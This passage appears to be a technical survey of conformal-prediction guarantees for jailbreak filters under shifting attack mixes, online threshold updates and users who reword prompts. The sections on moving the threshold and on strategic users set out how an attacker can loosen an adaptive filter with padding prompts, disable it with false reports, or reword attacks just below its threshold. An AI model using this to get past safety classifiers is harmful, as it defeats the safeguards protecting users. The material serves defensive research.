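In the two-family example, suppose the calibration set has 297 known attacks and three from the rare family, and the rare family's share of attacks then rises from 1% to 6%. Each rare attack gets a weight of 6, and each known attack gets 94/99, or about 0.95. The unweighted rule let any two calibration attacks fall below the threshold. When the new prompt is of a known kind, the weighted rule still allows two known attacks below the threshold, but no rare ones. If the new prompt belongs to the rare family, its own weight is 6/306 of the total, or nearly 2%. This exceeds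 the allowed 1%, so the filter has to block the prompt whatever its score, along with any harmless prompt that looks like one from the rare family.

Weighting makes the sample less informative, because a few examples count for a lot. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, gives the effective sample size as

( w₁ + … + wₙ )² / ( w₁² + … + wₙ² ).

For the 6% mix, the 300 attacks provide about as much information as 240 attacks drawn directly from that mix. If the rare family grows to half of all attacks, the 300 provide only as much as about 12, and if it grows to all of them, only its three examples count.

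Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to favour some wing designs and flow conditions, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. The weighted version's coverage varied more from split to split than coverage did without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

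Allowing for a change in the mix can weaken a guarantee more when it comes with a confidence level, as the company's does. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Most of the distribution has hardly changed, but any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as weak as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, so 300 attacks would count as about 14.

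The weights in the wing experiment were exactly right because the experimenters had created the shift themselves. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) allows for some uncertainty in these estimates while keeping a stated confidence level. But the company also doesn't know which of the prompts that passed were attacks. If it estimates the new mix from blocked attacks, it will undercount the family that its filter misses. When the rare family makes up 6% of attacks, it makes up only about 3.1% of blocked ones.

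The method also requires shared support, which means every kind of input that can occur under Q must have had some chance of occurring under P. If someone invents a technique that could not have appeared in the calibration set, its likelihood ratio is infinite, and the set contains no examples of it to reweight.

### Guarantees for every mix of named groups

If the company knows which families of attack exist but not which will grow, it can certify each family separately. If the miss rate is at most 1% in every family, it is at most 1% in any mixture of them, as long as the prompts within each family keep the same distribution. For two families and an overall confidence of 95%, the filter would have to catch all of 368 attacks sampled from each family. The company would have to collect the rare family's attacks deliberately, because a random sample would need about 36,800 attacks to include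 that many. Since the filter misses half of the rare family, the company could not certify that family until it improved the filter or blocked the whole family.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, generalised this idea. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[ f(X) × ( C − (1 − α) ) ] = 0 for every function f,

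where C is 1 when the prediction set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. No method can achieve this for every f without assumptions about the data, so they ask for it only within a class that the developer chooses. If f is constant, the condition is the ordinary average guarantee. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it gives coverage within that group. A smooth, non-negative f represents a shift that makes some inputs more common, with f as the likelihood ratio up to a constant.

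To achieve this, the method replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the input. It fits the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the scores as a function of the input. The method includes the new example in the fit and tries each possible score for it in turn. The guarantee then holds for every non-negative f in a finite-dimensional linear class at once, and the groups may overlap. For richer classes, where exact coverage is impossible, the method estimates the coverage that would remain under each shift.

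Small groups make the filter cautious. In the non-randomised version, coverage within a group G lies between 1 − α and

1 − α + (number of groups) / ( (n + 1) × Pr(X in G) ).

With two groups, 300 calibration attacks and a family that makes up 1% of attacks, the added term is 0.66. This is too large for the formula to limit overcaution, so the method may meet its guarantee by blocking everything in the family. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups and shifts that depend on labels as well as inputs. Its error term also grows as a group becomes rarer.

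An average guarantee can be badly wrong for some groups even before the mix of prompts changes. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that answers passed through Mohri and Hashimoto's filter for false claims were correct much less often when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training text. Their own method lets the promised probability of correctness vary with the question. For a question about shingles vaccination, a 90% promise meant deleting almost the entire answer, while a 63% promise kept most of it. The method also guarantees that these probabilities are accurate on average within chosen groups, such as medical topics.

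None of this covers a group that nobody named. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the right class of shifts is usually unknown, and that choosing one takes precise knowledge of the changes to expect. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested detectors for faulty machines and AI-generated images that could decline to judge difficult cases. The certificates allowed the error rate on accepted cases to exceed its limit in at most 10% of trials. The rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials in simulations with random splits, but in 9% to 30% of trials when the test data came from groups absent from calibration.

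A few hard groups caused most of the failures. In the image experiment, Zhou and Wang calibrated on four image generators and tested on three others. At a 20% error limit, a Clopper–Pearson certificate never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. Computing a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one reduced the failure rate in the simulations to between 0% and 7%. But this method has no formal guarantee for new groups, and at a 10% error limit it reduced the share of cases the detector judged from 62% to 2%.

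### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

A company that can't list the groups can instead protect against every distribution within a certain distance of P (a ball around P). *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures this distance with f-divergences, which average a convex function of the likelihood ratio over P. Total variation distance is one example. If the training data are exchangeable, the method produces prediction sets with nearly the right coverage for every test distribution in the ball.

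The drawback is that the ball includes the most damaging shifts of a given size, however unlikely they are. One example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common f-divergence based on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For the two-family filter, the smallest Kullback–Leibler ball around the original mix that includes the 6% mix also includes distributions with a miss rate of about 6%. That is close to the total variation bound and well above the actual miss rate of 3.47%.

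Someone also has to set the size of the ball. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the likely future shift from existing data, and they tested their methods on image collections that include newly gathered versions of standard test sets. The new images were collected separately from the originals, but nobody had chosen them for being hard to classify.

### Detecting attacks from an unfamiliar source

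If the company can't predict a shift, it may still be able to detect one. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for attack methods missing from the calibration data. They define a source as one attack method applied to one target model.

1. Reduce the target model's internal state to at most 32 numbers and measure how far it lies from the centre of each known source.
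2. Turn each distance into a p-value, roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far out.
3. For each source, average the negative logarithm of the p-value over the last ten prompts, then take the smallest of these averages.
4. Raise the alarm if this number stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Taking the smallest average means the alarm goes off only when no single known source can explain the recent prompts. A lasting switch from one known method to another should not trigger it, although it occasionally does while the last ten prompts include some from both.

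Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four open models in 330 set-ups, leaving out one source at a time. Each stream contained 1,000 attack prompts, with the unseen source taking over halfway. They set the thresholds using only known sources. The alarm detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. It gave no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and went off in 0.6% of streams that switched between known sources. A rival detector that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% of the unseen sources, but only 37.7% when limited to the last ten prompts.

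Requiring three high readings in a row improved detection. In a test with shorter streams, the alarm found 46.6% of unseen sources with this rule, compared with 37.6% when it went off at the first high reading. Chance spikes rarely last for three prompts, so the developers could set a lower threshold without causing more false alarms.

They then added the alarms to two existing jailbreak filters and replayed streams containing 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded. After an alarm, every later prompt in the stream went to a stricter review, which they assumed would always prevent harm. The filters alone stopped 39.7% and 30.4% of these attacks. The ten-prompt alarm added about 7 percentage points to each, and the cumulative detector added about 10. Between 8% and 16% of the prompts in these streams needed extra review, and every 100 extra reviews stopped five to eight attacks.

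These streams contained only attacks, so a company with mostly harmless traffic would first have to separate the attacks out. Detection rates were also higher for sources that looked less like any known source, with a correlation of 0.98 between detection rate and distance from the nearest known source across the eleven methods. If a new method produces the same p-values as a familiar one, no detector based on those p-values can tell them apart, even if the filter misses the new method far more often.

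### Do attacks look unusual?

A filter can learn what harmless prompts look like and flag everything else, instead of comparing attacks with earlier attacks. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, trained such a filter, T3, on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three language models convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. T3 checks how closely the prompt's neighbourhood matches that of the safe examples, and scores prompts with unusual patterns as suspicious. If attacks always look unusual, a shift from one attack to another would do little damage, because T3 doesn't rely on examples of attacks.

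Ganguly and colleagues' results show that adversarial prompts do not always fall outside the normal distribution, although their paper argues that they do so "by definition" because they must deviate from natural language to work. The table shows how many safe prompts T3 wrongly flagged when its threshold was strict enough to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in each collection. The ranges cover two versions of the filter.

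| Harmful prompts | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2–3% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 16–17% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45–54% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59–67% |
| XSTest (harmful requests worded much like harmless ones) | 81–88% |

On several collections of toxic text, T3 had far fewer false alarms than the specialised safety models it was compared with. But many dangerous requests are ordinary sentences. On XSTest, a random harmful prompt looked more unusual than a random safe one only 58% or 68% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had rewritten these requests to get past T3, either. Even at the thresholds in the table, the filter misses 5% of harmful prompts, five times what the company's certificate allows.

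### Shifts that the developer causes

The transfer bound assumes that the filter treats each prompt the same way before and after the change. A software update can break this assumption even if the prompts stay the same. Many filters are probes, simple classifiers that take the internal states of the chatbot's model as input, so replacing the model changes that input. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probes.

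They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates to public models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. By contrast, when Mistral's instruction-tuned model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts missed rose from 26.2% to 63.5%.

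AUROC, a common quality measure, barely reflected these changes. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. An update can shift all the scores together, which moves many of them across a fixed threshold without changing their ranking. Estimating the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts detected damaged probes much better. In the study's first group of updates, measured at many layers of the models, this check flagged 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones.

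Shire and Kim could also restore the false-alarm rate without new labels by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold. After the Mistral 7B update with the 15% false-alarm rate, the reset probe detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it. Resetting the threshold does not restore a certificate on the miss rate; for that, the company has to run labelled attacks through the new model. It also has to protect the stored prompts, since tampering with a small fraction of them can make the reset filter almost useless.

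Smaller changes can do similar damage. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the model and the questions fixed but varied the numerical precision of the model's weights and the temperature, which controls how sharply the model favours its top answers. They calibrated prediction sets for eight small models at 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched. When the models ran under one fixed setting but were calibrated under each of eleven others, coverage averaged 63.9%, and 50.8% for the worst choice. Average coverage fell only a few points on a dataset of phone commands, and some mismatches elsewhere raised it. Calibrating under every setting and using the most cautious threshold restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but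 produced larger prediction sets.

Changing the text around a question can also lower coverage, even if the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models while they answered alone, then showed them messages from other AI agents that all agreed on a wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Reweighting the questions can't fix this, because their distribution hasn't changed, and a budget for changes in the prompt mix doesn't cover it either.

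### When evidence can support a shift budget

A budget is most credible when many people send prompts independently and their habits change slowly. Each month, the company can label a random sample of traffic, including prompts that passed, and measure how much the mix of attack families has changed. Suppose it has recorded 19 monthly changes. If these and the next one are exchangeable, the next change will exceed all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/20. A budget equal to the largest recorded change would then cover the next one with probability at least 95%, but the exchangeability assumption now applies to monthly changes instead of prompts.

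A company also has to measure the shares precisely. With 300 labelled attacks a month, the estimated share of a 1% family has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the 0.5-point budget from the start of this section. A company that wants a budget this small needs much larger samples, or has to combine several months of data, which means it will notice changes later. It also has to allow for families it has never seen, since the recorded shares of known families give no information about new ones.

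An attacker has no reason to send prompts at the same rate as in earlier months. If the company normally receives 10,000 attacks a month, a program can use up a 0.5-point budget in minutes by sending about 50 copies of one prompt that the filter misses. An attacker who sends only one copy stays well within the budget and still gets through the filter.

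## Recalibrating on live traffic

A shift budget is a guess about future traffic. The company can also adjust its filter as prompts arrive, making it stricter after each error and slightly looser after each correct decision. The resulting guarantee holds even if an attacker picks every prompt, but it covers only the average error over a long run of traffic. That average can stay at its target even if every attack gets through.

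### Adjusting the threshold after every prompt

The method is called adaptive conformal inference. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for data whose distribution keeps changing. That version adjusts the error level used to choose the threshold. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) analyses a version that is easier to follow because it moves the threshold directly.

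Suppose the filter estimates the probability that a prompt is an attack and the probability that it is harmless. Each label's score is 1 minus its probability, so an unlikely label scores close to 1. When prompt t arrives, the threshold is qₜ.

1. The filter forms a prediction set from the labels that score at or below qₜ. The set can contain "attack", "harmless", both or neither. The company blocks the prompt if the set contains "attack".
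2. The company learns the true label. The error eₜ is 1 if that label is missing from the set and 0 otherwise, so an attack that passes always counts as an error.
3. The company moves the threshold to qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α), where η is the step size.

With a target error rate of 1% and a step size of 0.05, each error raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each correct set lowers it by 0.0005, so it takes 99 correct sets to reverse the increase from one error.

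The threshold cannot drift far. Above 1, every set contains both labels, so no error is possible and the threshold falls. Below 0, every set is empty, so an error is certain and the threshold rises. Since no single move is larger than η, the first and last thresholds differ by at most 1 + η. Adding up all the moves gives

last threshold − first threshold = η × (number of errors − αT),

where T is the number of prompts. Dividing by ηT shows that the average error is within (1 + η)/(ηT) of α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general form for scores between 0 and B and step sizes that never increase:

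| average error − α | ≤ (B + η₁) / (η_T·T),

where η₁ is the first step and η_T the last. For B = 1, a constant step of 0.05 and 10,000 prompts, the limit is 1.05/500 = 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points. The proof uses no probability, so it applies to any sequence of prompts, including one that an attacker writes in response to the filter's decisions.

With a constant step size of 0.05, the company can have at most 21 more errors than its target allows, however long the stream. This limit depends on the step size.

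| Step size | Errors allowed above target in 10,000 prompts | Total errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 103 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 121 |
| 0.005 | 201 | 301 |
| t^(−0.6), shrinking from 1 | 502 | 602 |

Large steps keep the count close to target but make the threshold jump around. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with any constant step, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold keeps returning to values so low that the next set is certain to be wrong and to others so high that it is certain to be right. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the correct value when the distribution is stable, but the limit for arbitrary sequences is looser.

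Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, it stayed near that target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a method with a fixed error level failed badly. It also performed well on the other 11 stocks they tested. Forecasters have a large advantage over a company trying to find the attacks its filter missed, because they learn each day's volatility soon afterwards, whatever they predicted.

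The guarantee also requires the company to let the filter block everything when the threshold gets high enough. If an engineer capped the threshold at 0.9, an attack whose "attack" label scores 0.95 would pass every time. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) explains that such caps break the proof because the threshold is a running record of past errors, and a cap deletes part of that record. The paper's algorithm leaves the threshold uncapped and takes an extreme action, such as choosing every option, when the threshold passes a limit.

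### Errors can all fall on attacks

If 100 of the company's 10,000 prompts are attacks, the filter can miss all of them and still have 21 errors to spare. The update rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose one prompt in every 100 is an attack that the filter misses, and it handles the other 99 correctly. The miss raises the threshold by 0.0495, the 99 correct results together lower it by the same amount, and the cycle repeats. The average error is exactly 1% even though the filter misses every attack.

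*Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the more general point that a method can meet its average target while systematically failing a group that makes up a share α of the data. Attacks are often a small share of a chatbot's traffic, so a filter could realistically fail on them in this way.

In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe an even less informative way to meet the target. An algorithm can output the full set of labels in 99% of rounds and the empty set in the rest, without looking at the data. As a filter, it would block 99 prompts out of 100 and allow the other. They also found that adaptive conformal inference can do something similar. When they ran it on stock data sorted by score, it met its average target by predicting the whole possible range on most days.

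The average guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many harmless prompts the filter blocks. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, treat the problem as a repeated game in which the learner's objectives are correct coverage and small sets. They cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee anything useful about the size of its sets on arbitrary sequences without further assumptions. Their strategy achieves the coverage target against any opponent and produces smaller sets when the opponent's behaviour is restricted.

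### Calibrating on attacks alone

The obvious fix is to update the threshold only after attacks, so that the average error is the miss rate. The same proof then limits the misses among any n attacks to 0.01n + 21. The first 100 attacks could include 22 misses, but the miss rate over the first 10,000 could be at most 1.21%. If attacks are 1% of traffic, it takes a million prompts to reach 10,000 attacks.

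However, the company has to know about every attack, including those the filter let through. Reviewers who look only at blocked prompts will never find the ones it missed. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies learning under this kind of feedback, in which the learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1, which for a filter means flagging the prompt.

If the company never discovers a miss, every attack it catches lowers the threshold by 0.0005 and nothing raises it. From a starting point of 0.5, about 1,000 caught attacks bring the threshold to zero, and the filter may stop catching attacks long before that. Partial discovery helps less than one might hope. In the long run, the update balances discovered misses against catches. If reviewers discover a share r of the misses, the true miss rate settles at

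α / ( α + r(1 − α) ).

The actual miss rate is about 2% when they find half the misses and about 9% when they find one in ten, although the company's records show 1%.

A company that updates on all traffic has a related problem, because it records a missed attack as a harmless prompt handled correctly. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) calculates how much such false reports weaken the guarantee. If m errors are reported as successes over T prompts, and no successes are reported as errors, the limit on the average error rises by m/T + αm/T. The first term comes from the imbalance in the reports and the second from extra drift in the threshold. If the company mistakes 100 missed attacks for harmless prompts, the limit on its average error over 10,000 prompts rises from 1.21% to 2.22%.

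Wang and colleagues also propose a partial fix. When the threshold is outside the range of possible scores, the true outcome is certain, so the algorithm can ignore any report that contradicts it. This keeps the threshold from drifting far outside the range. Within the range, however, the algorithm has to accept the reports it receives, and most undetected attacks would occur there. In their image experiments, random false reports made the prediction sets too large, because most rounds were successes and a random flip usually turned a success into an error. Undetected attacks have the opposite effect and make the filter looser.

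Even a company with good reviewers may lose labels, because evidence that a prompt was an attack can arrive weeks later. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that cannot track every decision until its outcome is known, so the designer has to choose which decisions to follow and for how long.

### Learning from a few reviewed prompts

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that needs no information about its past decisions. For each prompt, the method either outputs a prediction set or asks for the correct label, never both. A company could use it by holding a random share of prompts for human review and letting the filter decide the rest.

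The algorithm keeps a list of possible thresholds and a running weight for each. A reviewed prompt shows how every threshold on the list would have performed. The algorithm divides each loss by the probability of a review, so that a few reviewed prompts can be used to estimate losses over the whole stream. When it has to decide on a prompt itself, it picks a threshold at random, favoring those that have done well.

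If T is the number of prompts and M the number of thresholds, the method asks for labels in an average share T^(−1/3) of rounds, and its expected coverage is at least

chosen level − ( 2√(ln M) + 1 ) / T^(1/3).

For 10,000 prompts and 32 thresholds, the method requests about 464 labels, but the coverage could be 22 percentage points below the chosen level. Even with a chosen level of 100%, guaranteeing 99% coverage would take about 105 million prompts. The formula is somewhat pessimistic for a filter because it counts every reviewed prompt as an error, even though holding an attack for review does no harm. But it averages over all prompts, so most of the errors could still be on attacks.

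Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 types of risk. They trained a small classifier only on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy fell from 79% on new ordinary prompts to 59% on 6,404 prompts that had been rewritten to get past safeguards. On the rewritten prompts, with a chosen coverage level of 75% and 64 thresholds, the prediction sets contained the right label 72% of the time and averaged three of the 14 labels. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but the difference was modest considering that it used every label while the new method used about 5%.

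The guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, who may know the classifier and the algorithm in full but must choose every prompt in advance. The test prompts meet this assumption because nobody rewrote them in response to the filter under test.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) does allow an adversary who reacts to earlier decisions. The learner sees the true label only when the prediction set contains it, but it must still be told after every round whether the set missed. The company lacks this information about attacks that pass. Neither method handles an adaptive attacker whose successes go unreported.

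### The cost of a tight long-run guarantee

Full labels would not remove every difficulty. Gui, Barber and Ma studied how much is lost by enforcing a guarantee for arbitrary sequences when the data turn out to be independent draws (*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, November 2026). They require the number of errors to stay within κT^(1−β) of αT at every time T, so a larger β means a tighter limit.

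Enforcing the limit affects decisions differently above and below β = 1/2. Over 10,000 prompts, an ideal filter with independent errors at a rate of exactly 1% makes 100 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. With κ = 0.5, the limit allows a deviation of 50 errors at β = 0.5, which the ideal filter would rarely reach. At β = 0.7 it allows a deviation of only about 8, so an algorithm has to override good decisions to stay within it.

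Gui and colleagues measure how far a method departs from an ideal one that knows the true distribution by counting the rounds in which the correct answer is in one method's set but not the other's. The smallest achievable count grows like √T for β up to 1/2, which learning the distribution would require anyway, and like T^β above 1/2. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step corresponds to β = 1, the strictest case. With shrinking steps, adaptive conformal inference satisfies a looser limit, but its disagreements with the ideal method grow like T^((1+β)/2), faster than necessary for every β between 0 and 1.

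A simple alternative achieves the best rate by using ordinary split conformal prediction and intervening only when the next outcome could break the limit. It outputs every label if one more error would be too many, and the empty set, which forces an error, if one more success would leave too few. For the company, forcing an error would mean letting a prompt through, whether or not it was an attack, because the filter had recently made too few errors.

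A safety team would not want that, and the company can avoid it by dropping the lower limit on errors. Gui and colleagues also analyse limits that differ above and below the target, and the looser limit determines the growth rate. A company that enforces only a maximum can therefore make that limit tight and keep the √T rate.

### Guarantees for many groups at once

Bastani and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, called multivalid coverage. The developer names groups of inputs, which may overlap, and the algorithm brings coverage close to the target within each group, separately for rounds in which it used a low, medium or high threshold. A filter therefore can't make up for passing everything on some prompts by blocking everything on others. The guarantee holds against an adversary who sees all earlier rounds, provided the scores are not too concentrated at single values, which can be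 ensured by adding a little random noise to them.

In one test, Bastani and colleagues defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days and perturbed the stock returns differently in each. Their algorithm maintained the target coverage in every group, while adaptive conformal inference did not. On the data sorted by score, their algorithm adapted to the changing scores and gave intervals of reasonable width.

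For a group that appears n times, the coverage error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error is 10 percentage points after 100 prompts from the group and 1 point after 10,000. A company with a 1% target would need a lot of traffic from each group before the guarantee was useful.

Many online learning algorithms guarantee low regret, meaning that their total loss is close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that low regret in every group does not guarantee a useful bound on coverage. Multivalid coverage corresponds to a stricter condition, in which regret must also be low among the rounds that used any given threshold.

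Named groups can stop errors from concentrating on a recognisable kind of prompt, such as those in Welsh or those that mention nerve agents, but not on attacks. The algorithm needs a prompt's groups before it receives the label, and the label is whether the prompt is an attack. If 1% of the prompts about nerve agents are attacks and the rest come from chemistry students, the filter can miss all the attacks and still meet its target for the group. Smaller groups would help only if some visible feature separated the attacks from the students' questions, and a company that knew of such a feature could block prompts that have it. The algorithm also needs the true label after every round, so undetected attacks distort its calibration.

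### Moving the threshold on purpose

An attacker can exploit the update rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the filter blocks an attack because its "attack" label scores 0.4. The attacker sends 400 easy, harmless questions. The filter handles them correctly, so the threshold falls to 0.3 and the attack now passes. Each discovered miss raises the threshold by 0.0495, so the attack works three times before the filter blocks it again. If the company doesn't discover the misses, the attack keeps working.

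If the filter updates only on attacks, the attacker can still loosen it by using crude jailbreaks as padding. The filter is sure to catch them, and each catch loosens it slightly. Account monitoring might detect someone who sends hundreds of crude jailbreaks, but the attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Someone who wants to make the chatbot useless can raise the threshold instead. If the company treats user reports as true labels, 11 false reports of missed attacks raise the threshold from 0.5 to above 1. The filter then blocks roughly the next 90 prompts, whatever they contain, and it takes about 1,000 more correct decisions for the threshold to return to 0.5.

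A smaller step makes the threshold harder to push in either direction but slower to recover. At a step of 0.005, the attacker needs 4,000 easy questions to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and the attack then works 21 times instead of three. Once the threshold is low enough for the attack to pass, each further success requires about 99 easy questions at any step size, because the 1% target fixes that ratio.

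## When users change their inputs to get the decision they want

Loosening a filter by padding its traffic takes hundreds of prompts. When a filter refuses a prompt, most users take the simpler route of changing it. Two theories describe this behaviour. Strategic classification starts from what a user wants and how hard it is to change the input, while performative prediction starts from how a deployed model affects the data as a whole. Researchers have recently used these theories to build statistical guarantees that hold after users respond, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about how users respond.

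### What a change is worth to the user

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by counting books, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game with two players. The operator moves first and publishes a classifier. The user then sees the classifier and may replace the original input x with another input x′, at a cost c(x, x′). The user's best response is the x′ that maximises

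v(x′) − c(x, x′),

where v(x′) is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and −1 if it rejects it. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected user makes a change only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach, and then chooses the cheapest. The operator wants decisions that are right for the original inputs.

Suppose the company's filter blocks every prompt with a suspicion score of 0.5 or more, and users are willing to reword a prompt to lower its score by up to 0.2. An attacker whose prompt scores 0.65 can reword it to score just under 0.5 and get it through. The filter therefore blocks only attacks that originally scored at least 0.7. The company can go back to blocking attacks that originally scored 0.5 or more by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but then a nurse whose harmless question scores 0.4 also has to reword it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic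 Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which an operator regains perfect accuracy by raising a pass mark from 50 to 52, but this requires extra effort from people who had qualified all along.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cases where the cost of changing an input depends on how expensive each input is to reach, as with the price of the extra books. In these cases, only the accepted input with the lowest cost matters, because anyone who can meet that cost is accepted, however strict the classifier is elsewhere. On review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only slightly and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

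### A map from the model to its data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes how a whole population responds to a model, without representing individual motives. It uses a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that follow its deployment. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, this approach assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, whereas strategic classification specifies what each user is trying to gain.

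The performative risk of a model θ is its expected loss on data from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ. The model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on data from D(θ), so that retraining on those data returns θ.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error, as a coin example from the paper shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time before anyone predicts it, and each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true chance of heads. A model trained on old tosses predicts 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and further rounds settle at 75%, where the model is stable. But a model that predicts 83.3% has a lower average squared error, 0.183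 compared with 0.188. Its prediction is too high, since the true chance is then 76.7%, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

In the coin example, each correction is a fifth of the one before. The general theorem gives a condition for corrections to shrink in this way. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

W( D(θ), D(θ′) ) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models,

where W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let β be a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change, and γ the smallest curvature of the loss. If two deployed models differ by some amount, the models retrained on their data differ by at most εβ/γ times that amount. A strongly curved loss has a sharply defined minimum, so a small change in the data moves the minimum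 only a little. When ε is below γ/β, every round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point.

Without such a condition, retraining may never converge. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with 18,357 real credit records, letting applicants alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

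Stability also doesn't prove safety. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. A filter could be stable and still miss half of all attacks if no other filter the company could train would do better on the attacks that this one attracts. A guarantee therefore has to limit the error rate itself.

### Calibrating on the worst expected change

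*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) limits the effect of users changing their inputs by assuming in advance which changes they can make. Its method adds one step to split conformal prediction.

1. List the possible alterations, from no change at all to the best change a fully rational user would make.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score after every alteration and keep the worst.
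3. Set the threshold from these worst scores in the usual way.

If the original examples are exchangeable, their worst scores are too. The next example's prediction set therefore has at least a 1 − α probability of containing the right answer under every listed alteration at once. For the user who can lower a suspicion score by up to 0.2, the company would subtract 0.2 from each calibration attack's score before choosing the threshold.

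Real prompts need a richer list of possible alterations. Csillag and colleagues suggest deriving them from assumptions about how hard each change is to make, simulating users with a language model, or running a random search that repeatedly tries several nearby inputs and keeps the best one for the user. The alterations may depend on the scoring function but not on the final threshold, although the list can include the user's response to every possible threshold.

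They tested the method on students hiding their risk of dropping out, spammers disguising emails, and sellers inflating their expected revenue. All the alterations were simulated. The table shows how often the prediction sets still contained the right answer when the target was 90% and the alterations were based on assumptions about how hard inputs are to change. For the retrained model, they used the repeated retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied.

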